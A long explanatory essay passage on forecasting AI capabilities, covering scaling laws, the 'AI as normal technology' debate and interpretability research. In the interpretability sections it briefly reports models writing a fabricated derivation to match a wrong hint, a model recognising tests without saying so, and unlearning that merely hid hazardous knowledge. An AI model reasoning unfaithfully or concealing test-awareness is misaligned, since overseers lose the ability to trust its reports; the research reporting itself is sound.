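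Patel and colleagues got their average error of 2.4 points by extrapolating along one training run of one model. An error that small would be very good in a forecast for the next frontier model, but they did not forecast a large model's scores from smaller ones, and they tried no tasks in which a model acts as an agent. Their method also needs worked solutions, which experts can write only for tasks that somebody has thought of.

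### How small can the experiments be?

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) argues that scaling laws hold even for models below about 100 million parameters. Many researchers had concluded that the laws are unreliable at that size, which the paper attributes to poor training settings. If the paper is right, forecasters could benefit greatly by replacing expensive experiments with cheap ones.

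These settings, called hyperparameters, include the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. Lourie and colleagues fitted a scaling law to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. When they tried four combinations of settings at each size, they could see no law. With 16 combinations, they still couldn't fit one reliably. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

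Small models are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the combinations of settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries a few settings at each size will probably pick poor ones for the smallest models and mistake bad tuning for irregular progress. This supports the view that some of the apparent irregularity comes from how people measure progress.

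The same experiments show that forecasts from a well-fitted curve can quickly become unreliable. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times, each time to a separate sample of 128 training runs. The curves agreed near the tested sizes but diverged at larger ones, mainly because each sample gave a different value for E. Small models have losses well above E, so their results are weak evidence of where the curve will flatten.

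Lourie and colleagues found small experiments more useful for comparing designs. Researchers had needed nearly three years to settle which of two places was better for the "normalization" layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a manageable range. Lourie and colleagues reached the same answer with the compute of a handful of training runs with 1 billion parameters. But when they gave each design its own value of E and extended the curves far enough, the worse design eventually appeared better, so they trusted the comparison near the data instead.

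They also warn that a given loss corresponds to the same abilities only if the training data stay the same, which is a major restriction because developers change their data from one model to the next. Forecasting scores directly is also difficult, since an earlier study they cite found that as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably.

### GPT-4.5 and the question of usefulness

Even an accurate forecast of loss may be little help in predicting what people will do with a model. Bengio and colleagues note that scaling laws have held over about six orders of magnitude of model size, but stress that they are observed regularities and may fail beyond the tested range. They add that the laws predict technical measures rather than value to users, and give the example of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though it had improved about as much as the scaling laws implied.

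Average scores similarly don't show where a system will fail. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes several hypothetical self-driving cars that each succeed on 62.5% of journeys. If one fails mainly on winding roads, its owner can plan around that, but the owner of a car that fails in no recognisable pattern can't predict which journeys will succeed. A forecast of 62.5% would be correct for both cars, although the first is far more useful.

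A comparison by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, suggests that GPT-4.5 did not break the scaling law but was outperformed by models improved in a more effective way. In December 2026 he compared the pretraining losses of several models with their scores on AECI, the company's index of many benchmarks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the figures. GPT-4o had a loss of about 0.904 and scored 127, while GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, and scored 137. The extra pretraining therefore seems to have produced a real improvement, though the two models may also differ in their later training. But the reasoning model o1 scored 142.5 with the same loss as GPT-4o, and its successor o3 scored 149 with a loss of 0.902.

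This reply defends the law but weakens the claim that loss is the quantity to watch. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's abilities without changing its pretraining loss. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to improve markedly again only with GPT-5.3. Someone who followed only the loss would have seen almost no progress during the years when reasoning models arrived. Kaplan (2026) likewise writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

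Defenders of regular progress can answer that the later stages may follow their own laws. *Item Response Scaling Laws* cites one for repeated attempts. If a model tries a problem k times, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds follows −log(chance) ≈ u/k^v, where u and v are constants fitted to the test. If u = 2 and v = 0.5, the chance is about 14% for one attempt, 37% for four and 61% for sixteen. The law is most useful where a program can check the attempts. Forecasting a whole frontier system would require similar laws for reinforcement learning and for tools, and a prediction of how much developers will spend on each.

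## The case that AI is an ordinary general-purpose technology

The first two views concern what the next model will be able to do, while the third concerns what happens once a company has built it. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer science professor, and Sayash Kapoor present this third view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy as much as electricity did, but over decades, because people and organizations can't change how they work much faster than that.

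The word "normal" has caused some confusion. Narayanan and Kapoor call electricity and the internet normal too. In Persuasion's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan says that he and Kapoor are not AI sceptics. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

### Methods, applications and adoption

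Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three things that people often group together as "AI progress". Methods are techniques such as large language models. Applications are the products that developers build with these methods. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. The product's spread through society ("diffusion") may require new habits, new kinds of organization and new laws. A better method has little economic effect until someone turns it into an application and people reorganize their work around it.

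Methods can improve quickly, but Narayanan and Kapoor see limits even on this progress because AI researchers tend to herd around popular ideas. For example, researchers neglected neural networks for decades.

Applications take longer to develop where developers can't simulate the real world and mistakes have serious consequences. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data for improving the software. This took more than two decades because developers could safely add only so much driving in each round. Much of what an organization knows is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat this learning in every industry.

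Adoption is slowest where errors can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Simple models are easier to check. The essay's example of what can go wrong with a complex one is a tool for predicting sepsis, built by the health software company Epic. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so the tool was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

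People are slow to change even when little can go wrong. The essay cites a study in which 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that less than 1% of ChatGPT's users used its reasoning models on any given day, almost a year after OpenAI released them. These figures are too old to describe current use, but they show how little people can use a technology they already have access to.

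Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, the benefits of electric power barely appeared in productivity statistics. Factory owners who electrified gained little until they redesigned the whole factory around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. They had to discover these changes by experiment, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to go through a similar process with AI.

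### Why they reject a sudden takeoff

In a takeoff scenario, AI becomes general enough to automate much of the economy at once, or improves itself so fast that society cannot keep up. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that "sudden improvements in AI methods are certainly possible", but add that every improvement must still be built into applications and adopted before it changes the economy.

They therefore reject sudden social effects but can accept very fast gains in capability. In the guide, they tell readers not to adopt their view because GPT-5 was disappointing, or abandon it because of the next breakthrough. So their view is compatible with both of the earlier ones, and it is little help to a forecaster who wants to know what the next model can do. If anything, they think technical progress is easier to predict than social effects. They praise a 2021 essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo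 for its accuracy about the technology, and note that its predictions about social effects mostly went wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view is hard to test because no new capability would count as evidence against it, and they admit that many readers find it almost tautological. But they do make two testable predictions. They expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Fast calculation is an advantage in chess, but elections depend partly on chance, and they think skilled forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone could predict.

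Scott Alexander, who helped write the takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, objected that humans did not evolve to win forecasting contests and have probably not reached any such limit. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human skill depends on training and tools rather than biology, so better AI also makes human forecasters better. The point is reasonable, but it makes their prediction much safer, because it now compares AI alone with people who can use AI.

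Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that "recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI, would transform society quickly. In his machine-learning conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that an AI that builds its own successor would not automatically think like a human, transform the economy or become superintelligent. A new medicine, for example, often needs clinical trials with thousands of patients over 10 to 15 years, and a smarter model cannot calculate the results in advance.

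### The bottleneck argument

Underneath all this is a simple piece of arithmetic, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that someone can be accountable for. He estimates that the coding is "maybe one-third of the work".

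Suppose a project takes 30 days, ten of them spent on coding. If AI makes the coding a hundred times faster, those ten days shrink to a tenth of an eight-hour working day, or 48 minutes. The project still takes 20.1 days, so it is only about 1.5 times faster. The result changes a great deal with the share of the work that AI speeds up:

| Share of the work made 100 times faster | Length of a 30-day project | Overall speedup |
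|---|---|---|
| One third | 20.1 days | 1.5 times |
| Half | 15.2 days | 2 times |
| 90% | 3.3 days | 9 times |
| 99% | 0.6 days | 50 times |
| All of it | 0.3 days | 100 times |

The table supports Narayanan and Kapoor in its first rows and their opponents in its last ones. A firm that automates one step after another sees modest gains for a long time, then very large ones when it automates the last few steps, so bottlenecks can delay a sudden change without preventing it.

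The main question is whether better models can automate those last steps. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better models alone will not be enough to automate deciding and delivering. Narayanan adds that this work may grow as code gets cheaper. If the engineers in the example needed four more days to check what the AI had written, the project would take 24.1 days and the speedup would fall to about 1.2.

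### Unreliability as a bottleneck

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of neural networks, sees a bottleneck in the models themselves. He generally argues that they learn statistical patterns without a sound model of the world, so they fail unpredictably on unfamiliar cases, and that making them larger does not fix this. In his view, even if they perform very well at their best, people can't safely rely on them where an occasional error has serious consequences.

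As with the hypothetical self-driving cars, an agent's average score doesn't show whether its failures follow a pattern. If an agent that scores 70% has a 30% chance of failing at any task, a firm that gives it one task each weekday will get through a week without a failure only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, to see whether the agents were consistent, handled small changes, detected their own failures and avoided irreparable damage. Accuracy rose sharply over the period, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

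This is good evidence that a model can do much more than a firm can trust it to do unsupervised. But unreliability matters much less when answers are easy to check. A model that finds a correct proof once in a thousand attempts is still very useful if a program can identify the correct one. Marcus's objection is therefore stronger for medicine or law than for mathematics and much of programming.

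### What Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2026

They held to the core of their view through 2026. In a June essay, they examined software layoffs that executives had attributed to AI. The payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs and its founder credited AI, but the company had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Cases like this show that layoffs are poor evidence of what AI can replace, but they don't establish the prediction made by the word "won't" in the essay's title.

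Their emphasis has shifted on self-improvement. In the 2025 guide, they thought the field was nowhere close to it, though they conceded in a footnote that achieving it would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong. By July 2026, Narayanan was defending the framework "unless and until" there was a discontinuity of this kind. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organization whose work will include tracking progress towards self-improvement. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still expect the speed of human and organizational change to determine how quickly society changes.

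For *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), they worked with a larger team to give AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, and the papers' own authors reviewed the results. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days. They competently read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day and spent less than half their budget.

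Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge both problems, and also that they have a known position in the debate. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) supports the same conclusion, since the agents tested achieved at most 15% of the gains from a technique that human researchers had invented. Results like these can quickly become outdated because they apply only to the models tested.

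In his July keynote, Narayanan also doubted that AI was close to human creativity. He allowed for a few exceptions in narrow areas, such as problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but thought language models were nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries. He called these hypotheses that still needed testing. OpenAI's models have begun to solve open problems in mathematics, which is some evidence against his view. However, he had predicted that AI would keep improving at tasks where people can check the answer, as they can in mathematics.

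### Digital work and self-improvement

Critics reply that electricity is the wrong precedent. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories, but most office work already takes place on computers, which leaves it "poised for automation", according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). The article compares AI to the World Wide Web, which spread quickly because computers, modems and telephone lines were already in place.

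Narayanan and Kapoor concede that companies can now give users a new capability instantly, and that this has probably made diffusion slightly faster. But they argue that earlier technology already sped up the easy parts of digital work, so the remaining bottlenecks are harder to remove. Software engineering is the best test so far, because it is digital and lightly regulated. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that engineers adopted coding agents exceptionally fast, which supports their critics on the speed of adoption but not yet on the replacement of whole jobs.

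Prospect magazine's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) raises another objection, that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept much of this, since they never claimed that normal technologies have predictable effects. They recommend resilience, meaning institutions that can react to surprises, because they doubt anyone can foresee them.

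The most serious reply is that AI companies can use AI to speed up their own research without waiting for hospitals, courts or other firms to change. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted that the effective workforce of each leading American lab would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, as AI took over research and engineering. There is some evidence that progress has already accelerated. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports an estimate by the research organization METR that Anthropic's benchmark scores recently made two years' worth of gains in one year.

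Kapoor and Narayanan respond with the bottleneck argument again. Research also needs computing power, real-world data and good judgment about which ideas to pursue, so speeding up some parts even a hundredfold might add little overall. Lambert (2026), who works in the field, takes a similar position in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. He expects models to become superhuman at some kinds of engineering within a few years, which would make experiments much easier to run, but he doubts that this would make the models very different in nature.

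If these bottlenecks inside the labs turn out to be weak, capabilities could advance quickly while most firms are still learning to use older models. The economic benefits would still arrive slowly, because they depend on millions of people changing how they work. The harms might come sooner, because a single group with access to a powerful model could attack a computer network without waiting for anyone else to adopt it.

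## How much can be learned by looking inside a model

All three views are based mostly on external evidence about a model, whether its loss, its test scores or its effects on a business. Developers can also look inside the model, and if this revealed its untested abilities, it would remove one of the main reasons to think that new capabilities cannot be foreseen.

### Why the numbers alone explain little

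The developer can record every weight in a model and every activation (the number a neuron produces while the model processes a particular text). Someone who wants to know why a model answered "eight" can repeat the many billions of multiplications involved and get "eight" again, but even this complete record doesn't explain why the model gave that answer. According to Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* (2023), researchers understand the mathematics of a trained network exactly but don't know why it results in the behaviour they see.

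A network has no labelled sections like those in an ordinary program, because nobody designed its parts for a purpose. In a joint article on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Tom McGrath of Goodfire compare interpretability research to biology, because living things also have mechanisms that nobody programmed.

This sort of ignorance need not be permanent. Engineers ran steam engines long before they understood them, as Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* notes, and the effort to understand them produced thermodynamics.

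Another difficulty is that neural networks seem to spread concepts over many neurons. Many neurons look "polysemantic", meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes this observation from "superposition", a theory that would explain it. According to the theory, a network that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons uses a combination of neurons for each concept and reuses the same neurons in other combinations.

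Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example in which two neurons hold five concepts in this way. On a graph with one neuron's activation on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis, each concept is an arrow of length 1, and the five arrows are 72 degrees apart. A concept's score is the first activation times its arrow's horizontal coordinate, plus the second activation times its vertical coordinate. When only one concept is present, it scores 1, its two neighbours score 0.31 and the other two score −0.81, so a cutoff of 0.5 always picks out the right concept.

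The scheme fails when concepts occur together. If the concepts at 0 and 144 degrees are both present, each scores only 0.19, while the absent concept between them scores 0.62. A network can still use the scheme if its concepts rarely occur together, and few texts are about both sonnets and gearboxes. But a researcher who studies either neuron alone will find that it responds to several unrelated concepts.

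### Probes

A probe tests for a concept the researcher has already chosen. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains probes with an imaginary model of three neurons. The researcher runs texts about cats through the model and averages each neuron's activations, getting, say, 0.8, 0 and 0.35. These three numbers define a "cat" direction. For a new text, the researcher multiplies each activation by the matching number and adds the results. Activations of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.4 give 0.70, while 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.12, so the first text is much more likely to involve a cat. In practice, researchers also use texts without cats to find the direction that best separates the two groups.

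Probes take little compute, are often accurate, and are hard to beat as detectors. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, report that the individual neurons they picked out to detect harmful text usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Like a test, though, a probe finds only what someone thought to look for, which limits its value for forecasting. It also doesn't show whether the model uses the information it finds.

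### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers wanted a method that would produce the list of concepts by itself. The sparse autoencoder, which Anthropic (2023) applied to a small language model, is a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activations. It converts a set of activations, x, into a much longer list of "features", f, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds an approximation, x′, from the few that remain. Its training minimises

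|x − x′|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + ...)

The squared difference penalises a bad copy, the sum penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. If the superposition hypothesis is right, the total penalty is lowest when each real concept has its own feature. Researchers then label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

One feature in a 512-neuron model seemed to represent God. Anthropic later found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude. When its researchers strengthened that feature, Claude mentioned the bridge even in answers on unrelated subjects, which shows that the feature affected the model's output and was not just a pattern in the data.

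The early successes did not hold up well on larger models. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams produced different maps of the same model, and the "God" feature also responded to vaguely awe-inspiring text. The maps generally worked no better than simpler methods for practical tasks such as detecting lies. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford commentary, makes the same complaint about results on AxBench, a benchmark for such tools.

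Even a sensible label can mislead about what a feature does in a model. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both respond to the word "green". Suppressing one changed a model's answer about the colour of grass from green to red, but suppressing the other had no effect, because it mainly served the numerical codes for colours in web pages. The researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to change the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ranking averages 0.5, Claude scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature most. Information about which later features each one influenced improved the score to 0.381, and the best combination reached 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, but the usual way of labelling features was barely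 better than guessing on these hard cases.

### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing, which Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* introduced in 2025, tries to recover the steps a model takes from a question to an answer, something a list of concepts doesn't show. Researchers first train a "transcoder", which is like a sparse autoencoder but imitates what a model's neurons do with their input instead of copying their activations. They replace the neurons with it to get a "replacement model" built from labelled features. Then, for one prompt, they hold the model's attention (the mechanism that moves information between words) fixed. This makes each feature's influence on later features a simple multiplication, so the researchers can work backwards from the answer and graph what contributed to it. Finally, they suppress some of these features in the original model to see whether the answer changes as the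 graph implies.

In the best-known result, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a line ending in "grab it", and it completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that features for possible rhymes were active before the second line began, and that the model built the line to end with one of them. The researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word, so looking inside corrected a wrong belief about how the model worked. It did not reveal a new ability, because Claude's output already showed that it could rhyme.

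The method captures only part of a model's behaviour. The largest replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts, according to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the paper. If the chance of agreement were the same at each step, the two would agree on ten tokens in a row about once in a thousand attempts. Researchers can correct the replacement model for a given prompt by adding back whatever it got wrong, but these corrections appear in the graph without explanation. The method also holds attention fixed, so the graph cannot show why the model drew on one word rather than another.

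### The 2026 dispute over neurons

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders exist because most researchers gave up on reading neurons directly. In 2023, raters at Anthropic scored neurons in a small model on a 14-point scale of interpretability, and the median neuron got zero. *NeuronScope* (2026) also supports the view that single neurons are hard to interpret. It used AI agents to sort the texts that activate a neuron into groups by meaning, and typically found about five groups per neuron.

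Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, argues that the field misread its evidence. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, helped establish the standard view. In 2020 he and his colleagues used the example of a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that both share. Pool-table corners and the noses of bullet trains also activate it, and round shapes suppress it. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay two weeks later to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

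Cammarata's broader theory is that neurons pick up related meanings as they grow. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call the combination arbitrary. He also retrained the image model with a better design but the same size and data, and the share of interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost zero to between 99% and 100%.

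For language models, he and his colleagues used AI tools to audit neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model. They counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". About 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023 had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, in the much older GPT-2 XL.

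The comparison is not like for like, as Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything*. A fairer one comes from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, which reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL itself and sampled 500 of its neurons. An older Anthropic experiment, summarised in *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, gives yet another figure, from a change to the neurons' formula that was meant to make them easier to read:

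| What researchers counted | Model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable neurons, on the OpenAI team's most generous measure | GPT-2 XL | 1.7% |
| Neurons with one main meaning | GPT-2 XL | about 70% |
| Neurons that a person could quickly explain | Anthropic's models, before and after the change | 35% and 60% |
| Neuron poles with one main job | Qwen3-32B | about 90% |

GPT-2 XL did not change between 2023 and 2026, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools and different standards. Cammarata accepts that the share depends on the cutoff used. If weak activations count, for example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds to other voyages and to steam engines.

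Nanda thinks the line is too generous. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he calls the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture", and thinks that several of the examples still look polysemantic. The risk of misreading them is real, because an ingenious reader can find a common thread in almost any collection of texts. But in some of Cammarata's examples, the thread is hard to dismiss. One neuron responded to words beginning with "pr", to strings of apparently random characters in web addresses, and to some Bengali. When decoded, the strings contained "pr" words.

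#### Can a description predict what a neuron does?

Checking whether a description of a model's internals makes correct predictions is a better test than judging whether it sounds plausible. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues had AI agents write a short description of each neuron in another Qwen model. A separate AI judge then used the description to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time.

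Random text makes this fairly easy. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage per thousand, and the judge correctly classifies 95% of the passages of each kind. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge would pick 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, along with about 5,000 that don't.

Their harder test was to switch off a neuron, which damages the model's predictions, and then replace its strong activations with values the judge had estimated from the description alone. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo. That result is impressive for a sentence or two of English, though it covers only the strong activations of single neurons.

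Weak activations together seem to contribute a good deal to a model's ability, although Tigges and colleagues think they matter little. When the team switched off the weakest 92.2% for each text, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. But a small rise in loss can reflect a large drop in ability. Under the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, a 2.9% rise in Chinchilla's loss would be equivalent to shrinking the model to less than a quarter of its size. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in design and training data.

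#### What neurons contribute

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) asked what a neuron adds to the model's output, whereas earlier researchers had mostly asked what makes it fire. Whenever a neuron fires, it adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the running total that passes from layer to layer. Shone and Dunlap translated that list into words using the "Jacobian lens", a tool explained in *No Space Like J-Space* that estimates how a change in the running total affects the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts.

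Some odd neurons make sense when seen this way. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them.

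Shone and Dunlap found that facts were widely distributed in the model but still readable. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. This weakens the argument that knowledge spread across many neurons must be unreadable.

The 1% figure depends on the lens, which translates only what the model could put into words. Viswanath quotes an Anthropic estimate that the lens accounts for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda values the lens mainly for generating hypotheses.

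Together, the 2026 results make it likely that neurons are much easier to interpret than most researchers believed in 2023. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, independently found that circuits traced through neurons need no more parts than circuits traced through sparse autoencoder features, so the autoencoder may be unnecessary. But a list of what each neuron represents does not explain a model's behaviour, because neurons can play a different role in combination. In Nanda's example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, not counting larger groups, and frontier models have millions of neurons.

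### Written reasoning as a second window

Reasoning models are easier to study because they write out intermediate steps in ordinary language. A developer can read whether a model found a software flaw by recognising a familiar mistake, trying hundreds of inputs or working out something new. This helps the developer predict which other flaws the model could find.

The steps a model writes out are not always the steps that produced its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* describes an experiment in which researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a hard mathematics problem with a wrong hint. The model wrote a plausible derivation that led to the hinted answer, and circuit tracing showed that it had made up the derivation to fit that answer.

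Models can also reason without writing out their steps. A Qwen model correctly answers the question "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" without written steps, although it first has to identify the animal as a spider. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* lets visitors look for that intermediate step inside the model. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so developers will learn less from reading the reasoning that models do write.

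Researchers are therefore trying to turn activations directly into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a set of activations in words and another copy to rebuild the activations from the description. The reward was higher the more closely the rebuilt activations matched the originals. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model treated a situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers confirmed their main findings by other methods.

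### Can anyone read off an untested ability?

The founders of interpretability hoped that it might not only explain known behaviour but also anticipate safety problems in models not yet built. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) describes an early Anthropic paper that expressed this hope and noted that people kept discovering new capabilities in models years after training.

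No researchers have publicly identified an untested ability of a frontier model from its internals and then confirmed it. Shone and Dunlap's second article probably comes closest. They examined open models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. The models' test scores had fallen, but most of the unlearning methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it, and individual neurons helped show how it was hidden. The models' internals were better evidence here than the tests. However, Shone and Dunlap knew which knowledge to look for, because the models had it before the unlearning.

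In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) used the weights of GPT-2 Small and just one sample text to find hundreds of neurons that respond to the wider context of a passage. But these neurons are all in the first layer of a very small model from 2019, and knowing what a neuron responds to does not show what the model can do.

A model's ability to complete a long task depends on how reliably its internal mechanisms work together, so finding those mechanisms is not enough to predict the ability. Suppose an attack on a computer network takes 50 steps, and researchers find a mechanism in the model for every one. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole attack succeeds 61% of the time, but at 95% per step it succeeds only 8% of the time. To predict how often the attack would succeed, researchers would have to know each mechanism's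 reliability to within a few percentage points.

Two of the leading teams have turned to more immediate goals. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's group announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic towards monitoring models and investigating their misbehaviour. Cammarata thinks a full map may now be within reach, though he calls this part of his argument highly speculative.

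A sealed forecast would test whether researchers can predict a model's abilities by looking inside it. One team would get a new model's weights and could record its activations on ordinary text, but could not run it on any of the tasks being forecast. The team would write down the success rate it expected on each of a hundred varied tasks, including those it expected the model to fail. A separate team would then try to get the model's best performance on each task. The sealed forecast would have to beat a baseline forecast based on training loss and earlier models' scores, especially on tasks where the baseline was wrong. If the baseline was right about 80 tasks, most of the evidence would come from the other 20.

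Success would show that researchers can read the abilities of a finished model. To predict the abilities of a model still in training, they would have to make the same forecast from an early checkpoint, before those abilities existed. In small models, researchers have found attention patterns that form before a new ability appears, but nobody has yet shown that such patterns can reliably forecast the abilities of a frontier model.

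## How far the abilities of one model extend

Researchers can't yet read a full list of a model's abilities from its internals, so they have to judge its range from how people use it and how it scores on tests. Use and test scores are evidence for different kinds of generality, and economists' definition of generality is the older one.

### The economists' three criteria

*General Purpose Technologies*, a 1995 paper by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, sets out the three criteria for a general-purpose technology: wide use, continual improvement and further invention in the sectors that use it. The last two reinforce each other. For example, better computer chips make new kinds of software possible, and demand for that software helps pay for still better chips.

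AI is spreading, but survey estimates of how far vary widely. Baily and colleagues compare a US Census survey, in which about 9% of firms used AI, with a McKinsey survey, in which 72% did. These figures are now old, but they can both be right because the surveys asked different firms different questions. The Census Bureau asked a representative sample, mostly small firms, whether they had used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks. McKinsey asked mainly large companies whether they used it in at least one business function, such as marketing.

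OpenAI had over a billion weekly users and 2.5 million business customers in September 2026, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort*. Six months after opening an account, people were using the products about 50% more each day than in their first month and attempting twice as many different tasks. The increase in the variety of tasks is better evidence of wide application than the number of users, since a billion people could all be using a chatbot to write emails. Some of the growth may appear only because people who lost interest dropped out of the comparison.

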